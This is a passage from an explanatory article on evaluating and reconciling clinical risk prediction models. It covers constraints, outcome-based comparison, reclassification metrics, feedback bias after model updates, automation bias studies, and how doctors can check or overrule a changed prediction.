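Asking for a plausible mechanism is also a weak test, because people can usually find one. Extra treatment could explain why almost any risk factor looks protective, and it may well be the explanation for the bladder patients. A proposed mechanism is most useful when it predicts something researchers can check. For example, if treatment explains the BOXIT pattern, the difference between T1 and Ta should shrink or reverse among patients who received the same treatment.

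### When to constrain a model

A monotonic constraint on an input is justified when experts agree on the direction of its relationship with the outcome the model predicts, with the other inputs held fixed, and the data show the same general trend. Violations of that trend are then probably noise, especially if they change from one refit to the next. Constraints are particularly helpful when there are few patients, as in the prostate samples of 100 or 200.

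A constraint can also be a reasonable precaution when developers have good evidence that treatment causes a reversed pattern and doctors will use the model to decide on that treatment. But the constraint only hides the misleading effect, so doctors shouldn't read the constrained prediction as an estimate of the risk without treatment.

Developers shouldn't impose a constraint just because a pattern is surprising. If a reversal persists across refits and appears in other data sets, and treatment and selection don't explain it, the constraint may remove a real pattern from the model. This is especially likely when the reversal occurs only in some patients, as with PSA, because experts asked about an input in general will describe its usual effect. Constraints are also unsuitable for inputs such as blood sodium, where both low and high values are dangerous.

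When the evidence is unclear, developers can keep both versions and compare their predictions for each patient. If the two predictions are close, as they were for the 76-year-old, the dispute about stage makes little difference to the patient's care. Outcomes are most worth collecting for patients whose two predictions differ widely.

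## What outcome data would show which prediction is better?

The most useful outcomes come from the patients whose predictions changed. If the old model gave them a 20% risk and the new one gives them 8%, developers can count how many of them have the event and see which figure is closer to the observed rate. These have to be patients whose data went into neither model, because a model that has fitted chance features of its training patients will look accurate on those patients even if it has learned nothing that applies to others.

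Data from patients whose predictions stayed the same can't show which model is better. There are usually so many of these patients that an average over everyone hides the difference between the models, as with the rare combination that quadrupled some patients' risk but removed only about 1% of the overall uncertainty.

The AUC has the same weakness. In *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, Austin and Steyerberg (2012) studied 8,635 Canadian patients with heart failure. When they added whether a doctor had described the patient as frail to an established risk score, the AUC for death within 30 days rose from 0.753 to 0.754. In their simulations, a new risk factor improved accuracy less when it was rare, when it overlapped with an existing input, or when the old model was already good. Adding a rare combination to a good model may therefore barely change the AUC.

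### How many patients it takes

If a patient whose predicted risk changed from 20% to 8% avoids the event, that outcome favours the new figure by a factor of only 0.92/0.80 = 1.15. If she has the event, it favours the old figure by a factor of 0.20/0.08 = 2.5. These factors multiply across patients, so 6 events among 72 such patients would favour the new figure by about 42 to 1, and 14 events would favour the old one by about 110 to 1.

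To plan a test, let p₀ be the old prediction and p₁ the new one. If the new one is right, the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of rejecting the old one at the usual 5% level is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a shift from 20% to 8%, n is about 72, and for a shift from 20% to 18%, it is about 3,060. If only 1% of a hospital's patients have a similar shift, the hospital would have to follow about 7,200 patients in the first case and 306,000 in the second. Hospitals can therefore test large shifts against outcomes fairly quickly, but most have too few patients to test small ones.

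Developers can pool patients with different predictions, such as everyone whose predicted risk fell by at least 5 percentage points, and add up each model's predictions. If the old model predicts 66 events among 300 such patients, the new one predicts 31, and 35 occur, the old model's total is off by about four standard deviations and the new one's by less than one. Patients whose predicted risk rose need a separate count, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

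The event rate itself is also worth checking, since both predictions may be wrong. If 100 events occur among 720 patients whose predicted risk moved from 20% to 8%, the multiplied factors favour the old prediction by about 145 to 1. But the observed rate is 14%, and 720 patients are enough to show that it clearly differs from both predictions.

### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein turn this kind of comparison into a procedure for correcting both models. Their method, called Reconcile, appears in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* and works as follows:

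1. Choose how large a difference between two predictions counts as a disagreement, and what share of patients is small enough to ignore.
2. In fresh data, find the patients on whom the models disagree. Separate those for whom the first model is higher from those for whom the second is higher.
3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the observed event rate.
4. Find the worst miss, measured as the group's share of all patients times the squared error in the average. Correct that model by adding or subtracting the error for everyone in the group.
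5. Repeat until the models disagree on fewer patients than the chosen share.

If the two models' average predictions in any such group differ by d, at least one average must be off by d/2 or more, because their distances from the observed rate add up to at least d. With averages of 20% and 8%, at least one model is off by 6 percentage points or more. Both are off by exactly 6 if the observed rate is 14%.

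Here is an invented example with 10,000 fresh patients, in which a disagreement is a difference of more than 5 points:

| | Patients | Old prediction | New prediction | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model lower | 600 | 20% | 8% | 54 (9%) |
| New model higher | 400 | 15% | 30% | 88 (22%) |

The largest error is in the old model's predictions for the 600 patients, which are 11 points too high, so the procedure first lowers them to 9%. For the 400, the new model's predictions are 8 points too high and the old model's are 7 points too low, so the procedure corrects the new model's to 22% and then does the same for the old model's. The new model was nearly right about the patients whose risk it lowered but wrong about those whose risk it raised, and judging it only as a whole would have hidden this difference.

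Each correction lowers the corrected model's average squared error by the group's share times the square of the correction, apart from rounding. The error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. The result is the original model plus a list of corrections, so it may not be the same kind of model as before. This process can produce a better model from two equally accurate ones.

Roth and colleagues emphasise that the procedure guarantees only that the models' predictions will agree. It stops once they do, even if the predictions are wrong. It can also leave a few patients for whom the predictions still differ. The researchers suggest that a hospital can give each of these patients more expert attention because there are few of them.

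When the new model has an extra input, the old model can miss without having made an error. In the blood marker example, the old model's 20% was right across all patients with the same record. The procedure would still correct that figure among patients with the marker, but only because the marker carries information about risk.

### Later versions of the procedure

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, credit risk and repeat offending. It always finished within 7 rounds, although the theoretical limit was at least 344, and in nearly every case no disagreements remained. But they counted only differences of more than 20 percentage points as disagreements, so a shift from 20% to 8% would have passed as agreement.

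They also merged larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another. This worked much better than a majority vote when some models made random predictions, though the result depended somewhat on the order of merging. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) extends pairwise reconciliation to a set of similarly accurate models, starting with the pairs that disagree most. Behzad and colleagues adapted the procedure to models that disagree about how much a treatment helps a given patient.

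*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) uses a similar example to show that getting models to agree on the numbers can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose half of the patients are certain to be healthy, half are certain to be ill, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The first model gives the healthy patients a 40% risk and the ill ones 20%, so doctors treat nobody and are right about the healthy half. The second gives the healthy patients 60% and the ill ones 40%, so doctors treat only the healthy patients and are wrong about everyone.

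The first model's predictions average 30%, the second's average 50%, and half of the patients are ill, so Reconcile adds 20 points to each of the first model's predictions. This makes them identical to the second model's. The first model's squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but doctors who use it are now wrong about every patient, as they are with the second model. Du and colleagues add a step that compares predictions with outcomes among the patients for whom a model recommends each action. Here, that step would show that none of the patients recommended for treatment are ill.

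### Why reclassification scores can mislead

Many studies of new markers report the net reclassification improvement (NRI), which counts how many people's predictions moved in the right direction. It is the sum of two differences:

- among people who had the event, the share whose risk rose minus the share whose risk fell
- among people who didn't, the share whose risk fell minus the share whose risk rose

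The NRI focuses on the patients who moved, which seems to be exactly what we want. But it can give a good score to a useless marker. Suppose the old model is perfectly calibrated, and the marker has no connection with the outcome:

| Old prediction | Marker | Patients | Events | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | present | 250 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | absent | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| 40% | present | 250 | 100 | 50% |
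| 40% | absent | 250 | 100 | 40% |

Predicted risk rose for 100 of the 250 people who had the event and fell for 25, which adds 0.30 to the net reclassification improvement (NRI). Among the 750 who didn't have the event, it fell for 225 and rose for 150, which adds 0.10. The NRI is therefore 0.40, although every change made the prediction worse. The integrated discrimination improvement, which averages the size of the changes, is also positive, at 0.03.

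This happens because the new model raises high risks and lowers low ones. People at high risk have more events, so most events occur among people whose predictions rose, and the marker appears to add information that the old model already captured. Overfitting has much the same effect. According to Van Calster and colleagues, an overfitted model tends to give risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

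Counting only movements across a treatment threshold, as some versions of the NRI do, doesn't fix the problem. At a threshold of 45%, the only patients who cross are the 250 who moved from 40% to 50%. They include 40% of the people with events and 20% of those without, so the NRI is still 0.20. But their real risk is 40%, which is below the threshold, so doctors shouldn't treat them.

It is better to report the following:

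- how many patients moved in each direction, with both average predictions and the observed event rate
- the calibration of each model, and the change in average squared error
- how many more people with the event, and how many more without it, the new model would select for treatment
- the change in net benefit, which puts those last two numbers on one scale

Net benefit weighs unnecessary treatment by the odds at the treatment threshold t:

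change in net benefit = (extra people treated who have the event − extra people treated who don't × t/(1 − t)) / all patients

In the example, the new model selects 100 more people with the event and 150 more without it. At a 45% threshold, net benefit changes by (100 − 150 × 0.82)/1,000, or about −0.023. The new model is therefore worse by net benefit, although it is better by the NRI. It is also worse by average squared error, which rises from 0.165 to 0.168.

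### Other hospitals and later years

New patients from the hospital that supplied the training data are referred, examined and treated in much the same way as the original patients. Testing on patients from other hospitals shows whether a prediction depends on those practices. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. The model overestimated risk in 4,888 patients from Innsbruck, Austria, even though the disease was more common there (44% of patients, compared with 31% in the original group).

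The model's calibration slope in Innsbruck was 0.63, which means that the real differences in risk between patients, measured in log-odds, were only 63% as large as the predicted ones. If the same were true of a single new input, a predicted fall from 20% to 8% should have been a fall to about 11%, so the prediction would have moved in the right direction but much too far. Re-estimating the model's weights on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

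Data from later years provide a different test, because medical practice changes even within the same hospital. European fertility clinics, for example, now transfer fewer embryos at a time and have become better at freezing them, which can make models that predict IVF success less well calibrated. A model that fails for this reason may have been accurate when it was built.

But an artifact can also appear in data from other places and later years if the care that produced it is the same there. If hospitals everywhere give pneumonia patients with asthma the same intensive treatment, every new data set will seem to confirm that asthma is protective. Testing at one hospital that treats these patients differently is more informative than testing at ten more that treat them the same way, so it makes sense to choose sites that differ in care and to record those differences. If the low death rate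 disappears where asthma patients get ordinary care, treatment is the likely explanation.

### Searching for groups where a model is wrong

These tests assume that developers know which group to examine. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, describe the unfairness tree, or utree, a method of searching for such a group. It needs only predictions, outcomes and some facts about the patients, which can include ones the model doesn't use.

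For each fact about the patients, such as age, the method sorts them in order and, at each possible cutoff, compares the share of observed events below it with the share of predicted events below it. If patients under 50 have 20% of the actual deaths but 35% of the predicted ones, the gap at age 50 is 15 points. The method finds the largest gap, then shuffles the patients' outcomes and predictions 500 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. If the real gap is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones, the method splits the patients at that cutoff and searches again within each half.

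Because the method compares shares, it can't detect a model that doubles everyone's predicted risk. Developers need to check the overall average separately. They could also add the size of each patient's shift in predicted risk to the facts to search, which would show whether one of the models does worse among patients whose predictions changed.

In simulations with 1,000 patients, the method detected a difference about 5% of the time when there was none, as intended. When the error was large enough to turn a true 20% risk into about 29% in the worst-affected group, the method detected a difference 94% of the time. But when the error only turned 20% into 22%, the method identified the variables responsible 6% of the time. Combinations of variables were harder to find than single ones.

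Neher and Wolfson also tried it on six models of death after a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in the GUSTO-I trial. The models had similar AUCs (0.78–0.82) and looked well calibrated overall, but one of the better models clearly underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the US who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Most of the groups combined at least three such facts.

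Because the method searches for the largest errors, it tends to exaggerate them. Neher and Wolfson call the estimates exploratory and checked them on a fifth of the patients, whom they had kept out of the search. The patterns mostly held up, especially in groups of at least 50.

Treatment can also make an accurate model look wrong. If doctors give an effective drug to most patients in some group, fewer of them will die than a model of untreated risk predicts. The method therefore estimates what would have happened without the treatment, using one model of the outcome in untreated patients and another of who gets treated. The estimate is reliable if either model is right, as long as no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That was a reasonable assumption in GUSTO-I, which assigned patients to drugs at random.

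### When doctors act on the prediction

The problem gets worse when the prediction leads to treatment. Suppose a group of patients has a 20% risk without treatment, and the old model correctly predicts this. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and the treatment cuts the risk by 60%, so 8% of these patients have the event. After developers retrain the model on the hospital's records, it predicts a risk of 8% for the group. About 8% of similar new patients at the same hospital have the event, so the new model appears accurate and the old one appears to overestimate risk. If doctors then stop treating these patients because 8% is below the threshold, their risk goes back up to 20%.

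Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied what happens when hospitals keep updating a model after doctors have acted on its predictions. In their example, a drug makes emergency admission more likely. A model detects the added risk, and doctors take their patients off the drug. The next model is trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, so it underestimates the drug's risk.

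Repeated updates can make predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and for every 10 points of predicted risk, doctors do enough to lower the real risk by 5 points. The first model predicts 40%, so the real risk falls to 20%. The second model, trained on those outcomes, predicts 20%, so doctors do less and the real risk rises to 30%. Later models predict 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the predictions settle near 27%. If doctors responded twice as strongly, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 0% forever. A patient's predicted risk could therefore change a lot after an update even if nothing about her or her disease had changed.

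Liley and colleagues assume that each model uses only the newest data and completely replaces the last one. Real updates are less tidy, but the basic bias doesn't depend on these details. The stable 27% in the example is accurate only while doctors respond to it in the same way, and it is not the patient's risk without treatment. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of building the model can appear to perform worse after an update, which might lead a hospital to reject it.

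One remedy is for a hospital to choose some patients at random and never calculate their scores. Predictions then can't affect their care, so their outcomes show the risk under the care doctors would give anyway. Liley and colleagues point out the ethical problem that these patients lose any benefit of the score. An easier option is to calculate the new prediction but hide it from doctors. This prevents the new model from influencing the outcomes used to judge it, but doctors still act on the old one.

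Neither option reveals the risk without treatment, because doctors will treat some patients on their own judgment. A trial can measure that risk by randomly assigning treatment among the patients for whom the two predictions lead to different decisions. If these patients have a 20% risk untreated and 8% treated, as in the example, a trial with about 130 in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The untreated group would also show whether 20% or 8% was the better estimate of untreated risk. Such a trial is ethical only if doctors are unsure whether these patients need the treatment.

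A hospital could instead randomise which model's prediction doctors see and compare patients' outcomes. This would show which model leads to better care, including any effect of doctors ignoring its predictions, but it would need more patients because many would get the same treatment either way.

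## What can be done about a single changed prediction?

A doctor who has to decide today whether to treat a patient can't wait for the outcomes of 72 similar patients. Suppose she enters a new blood result, the predicted risk falls from 20% to 8%, and she normally treats anyone above 15%. She can't prove which prediction is right, but she can estimate how likely each explanation for the drop is and start with the ones that are easiest to rule out.

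### How likely is an entry error?

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 3% of entries contain an error, and a large shift follows 60% of the wrong entries but only 2% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 entries, 300 are wrong, and 180 of those cause a large shift. Of the 9,700 correct entries, 194 do. Entry errors therefore cause 180 of the 374 large shifts, or 48%, even though they are rare. As a formula (Bayes' rule), this is

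P(error given a large shift) = (0.03 × 0.60) / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.02) = 0.48

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Chance that an entry error caused the shift |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 1% of entries are wrong | 23% |
| 10% of entries are wrong | 77% |
| A large shift follows 20% of wrong entries | 24% |
| A large shift follows 0.5% of correct entries | 79% |
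| A large shift follows 10% of correct entries | 16% |

If a model often jumps after correct entries, as in the last row, a jump is weaker evidence of a typing mistake. But this is no reason to trust the new prediction, since a model that jumps so often may well have large estimation errors. The other 52% in the original example covers estimation errors, artifacts and usable patterns together, so it isn't the chance of a hidden pattern.

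Suppose the doctor compares the entry with the laboratory's report, and this check catches 90% of errors and never flags a correct entry. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance of an entry error falls from 48% to about 8% (18 of the remaining 212 shifts). A hospital could replace the invented figures with real ones by checking a few hundred entries against the original documents.

### An order of checks

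1. Verify the entered value, including its unit, decimal point and date, and whether it belongs to this patient. It also helps to find out what the model assumed before, since the software may have filled a blank with a default. This check is quick, and if the value is wrong, the later checks would examine a patient who doesn't exist.
2. See whether the training data include similar patients. If nobody had this combination of inputs, agreement between refitted models in the next check would be falsely reassuring.
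3. Look at the spread of the shift across refitted models, if the developers can provide it. Otherwise, enter slightly different values and see how much the prediction changes. If the direction of the shift isn't stable, there is little point in looking for a medical reason for it.
4. Ask whether treatment or testing could explain the direction. A shift that survives the earlier checks can still be an artifact, like the asthma pattern.
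5. Compare the risks that still seem plausible with the decision threshold. This comes last because the earlier checks determine how wide that range is.

A busy doctor can look at the threshold earlier. If every plausible risk is on the same side of it, checks 2 to 4 can wait. She should still verify the entry, because a wrong value stays in the record and affects later predictions.

For the second check, some software displays similar cases. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a tool for a neural network that classifies single ECG heartbeats as normal or one of three abnormal types. The tool shows the 50 training heartbeats whose internal values in the network are most similar, along with their correct types. If 45 of them are normal, a prediction of "normal" has more support than if only 25 are. Users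 can also stretch or flatten part of the heartbeat and see whether the prediction changes.

The network classified 98.3% of test heartbeats correctly, but only about 70% of the two rarest types, which made up 2.7% and 0.8% of the data. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would trust the network too much on those two types. Some physicians who tried the tool were puzzled when the "similar" heartbeats looked nothing like the one in question. They didn't consider that the training data might contain too few good matches.

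### When another measurement is worth more than an explanation

An attribution can show the doctor which entry changed the prediction, and therefore which value to verify. After that, further explanation of the same model usually adds little, because it provides no new information about the patient.

Suppose the doctor in the example hasn't yet checked the blood result, and there is a 48% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, the earlier estimate of 20% still applies. If it is right, assume that the new estimate of 8% is correct. She should then act on the weighted average risk, 0.48 × 20% + 0.52 × 8%, or about 14%. This is just below her threshold of 15%, so without further information she wouldn't treat.

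A repeat blood test that settles the question would change this decision in 48% of such cases. By the net benefit formula, treating a patient whose risk is 20% is worth 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.06, so the test is worth 48% of that, or about 0.03 per patient. Among 1,000 such patients, that is as good as treating 28 more people who would have the event, without treating anyone unnecessarily. If the old prediction had been 12%, the test would be worth nothing for this decision, because she wouldn't treat the patient whatever the result.

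Which measurement to take next depends on what is in doubt. Repeating the blood test helps if the result may be wrong. If the result is right but the doubt is about what the model learned from it, getting the same result again would not resolve that doubt, and a scan or an examination that bears directly on the disease would be more useful.

### Do people notice wrong predictions?

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

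In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model's predictions help clinicians. They asked 457 hospital clinicians whether patients' breathing failure came from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if they also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

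Deliberately biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. One of them gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heatmaps meant to explain the predictions highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. These explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points, according to the news site Healthcare Dive, and that gain could be due to chance.

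Explanations may do little to improve users' accuracy, even when the model is right. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which a model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones brought no significant improvement.

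The heartbeat study shows how people can notice a mistake and then explain it away. Eleven physicians and three medical students used two displays, one highlighting the most important parts of the heartbeat and the other showing similar heartbeats. With the highlights, they agreed with 73% of the wrong predictions and 64% of the correct ones. With the similar heartbeats, they agreed with 48% of the wrong predictions and 70% of the correct ones. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the right answer when using the highlights, then talked themselves out of it. One began to call a heartbeat abnormal, saw that the network had labelled it normal, and found features to justify that label.

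The study was small, each person saw only four wrong predictions per display, and the results varied a lot between people. But it suggests that a doctor's surprise at a shift may not last once she starts looking for reasons the software could be right.

Newer experiments mostly agree that wrong advice does harm, though not equally to everyone:

- In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right management in 84.0% of breast-imaging assessments when a language model's risk estimate was correct, and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Early-stage trainees suffered most.
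- *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.
- NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who could consult an error-free version.

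These experiments included far more errors than a good model would make, and the participants had few ways to check anything, so the losses in practice are probably smaller. A doctor who sees a prediction change suddenly also has a warning that most of the participants lacked.

A study of skin diagnosis had a more encouraging result. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice didn't mislead clinicians, who did best with a prediction and no explanation. However, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu says physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Clinicians' resistance to wrong advice may therefore depend on forming their own opinion first.

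HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* mentions one remedy, making users commit to a first hypothesis before they see the AI's output. A doctor can do the same by writing down which way she expects the risk to move, and roughly how far, before she enters a new value. In the prostate cancer experiment, clinicians who compared explanations afterwards did no better than guessing.

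### Flags for unreliable predictions

Software could also warn the doctor that a particular prediction is doubtful. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* (Myers, Ng and colleagues, 2020) describes a score for this, developed at MIT and IBM. The score compares the model's prediction with a second estimate that requires only summary statistics of the training data.

The researchers describe the patients who had the event by their average inputs and the correlations between them, and do the same for the patients who didn't. They draw at least a million artificial patients from each description, run them through the model, and see how common a given prediction is in each group. If ŷ is the model's prediction, π the event rate, and β the number of times more common that prediction is among artificial patients with the event, then

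second estimate = βπ / (βπ + 1 − π)

unreliability = |second estimate − ŷ|

For example, suppose the event rate is 7%, the model predicts 30%, and this prediction is three times as common among artificial patients with the event as among those without it. The second estimate is then 18%, so the unreliability is the difference between the two estimates, 0.12.

Myers and colleagues tested the score on GRACE, a widely used formula for the risk of death within six months of a heart attack or a similar emergency. They used 29,286 patients whose data had not been used to develop the formula. Among the 1% of predictions with the highest unreliability (above 0.11), GRACE underestimated the risk and ranked patients much less accurately than among the other 99%. An older measure called the trust score, which compares a patient's distance from training patients who had the event with the distance from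 those who didn't, failed to identify a group whose patients GRACE ranked less accurately.

The published formula is limited for the doctor's purpose because it depends on the patient's inputs only through the prediction. Two patients with the same predicted risk get the same unreliability score, even if one of them is very unusual. This may also explain part of the test result, because patients with similar predictions are harder to rank.

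Myers and colleagues warn that a low score isn't reassuring, because the two estimates can agree and both be wrong if the inputs contain little information about the patient. For patients with high scores, they recommend collecting more data, possibly from other risk measures. Riley and colleagues argue more generally that each risk estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty, which would give the doctor a range to compare with her threshold.

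Another approach is to hide doubtful predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians who decided how to treat breathing failure. The table covers decisions where the model's prediction was nearly always wrong.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
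|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians saw a message leaving the decision to them, and they had confirmed they understood that this didn't mean the patient was healthy. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it to mean that, or that the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. The flag was also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

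A doctor who sees such a warning should therefore treat it as missing information rather than as a low risk. She also shouldn't automatically go back to the prediction from before the shift, which may be just as unreliable.

### When to overrule the model

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because the injury is certain, its effect is large and obvious, and the formula has no input for it. Meehl and his later co-authors also warned that people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

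*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether experts know anything useful that a model's inputs leave out. The test pairs patients whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly identical, then swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the decisions contain no extra information, swapping them should improve their accuracy about as often as it reduces it.

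They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The usual risk score for these patients has nine inputs, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, but doesn't include blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home.

Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, only 44 differed in both decision and outcome, and a swap made a difference only in those. In 42 of the 44, doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome and sent the other home. If the doctors had no extra information, we would expect about 22.

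Yet the doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1. The rule would have caught 98% of bad outcomes while admitting 80% of patients. The doctors caught 99% but admitted 86%. Doctors can evidently know something that the score doesn't include and still use it inefficiently.

The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That is doubtful here, because a patient in hospital is more likely to get an urgent procedure. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and that they counted readmissions. These points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it. In a follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah found that human judgment can improve predictions for cases that researchers can identify in advance, even where algorithms are better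 on average.

The American College of Surgeons' *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition* (2023) describes a study that found less benefit from combining surgeons' judgment with a risk calculator. Researchers texted surgeons just before 216 operations and asked whether the patient's risk of complications was below average, average or above average. A model based on these answers had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a standard risk calculator. Combining the two also gave 0.83.

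This is good evidence against routinely adjusting the calculator's predictions by gut feeling. It is weaker evidence against rare, well-founded overrides, because a three-level answer can't convey a decisive fact about one patient, and anything that affects few patients barely changes the AUC. The sample was also small, and most of the surgeons worked in trauma and emergency care.

The doctor whose patient's predicted risk fell from 20% to 8% therefore has good grounds to overrule the new prediction if she knows a specific fact that the model lacks and has independent evidence that the fact strongly affects the outcome. Unease about the size of the drop is a reason to go through the checks, but not to overrule the prediction.

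She can often adjust the prediction instead of discarding it. If the patient takes a drug that triples the odds of the event, and the model has no input for it, a risk of 8% becomes about 21%, which is above her treatment threshold. She should first check that the model doesn't already account for the drug indirectly, for example through a test that doctors order for everyone taking it, because the adjustment would then count the same information twice.
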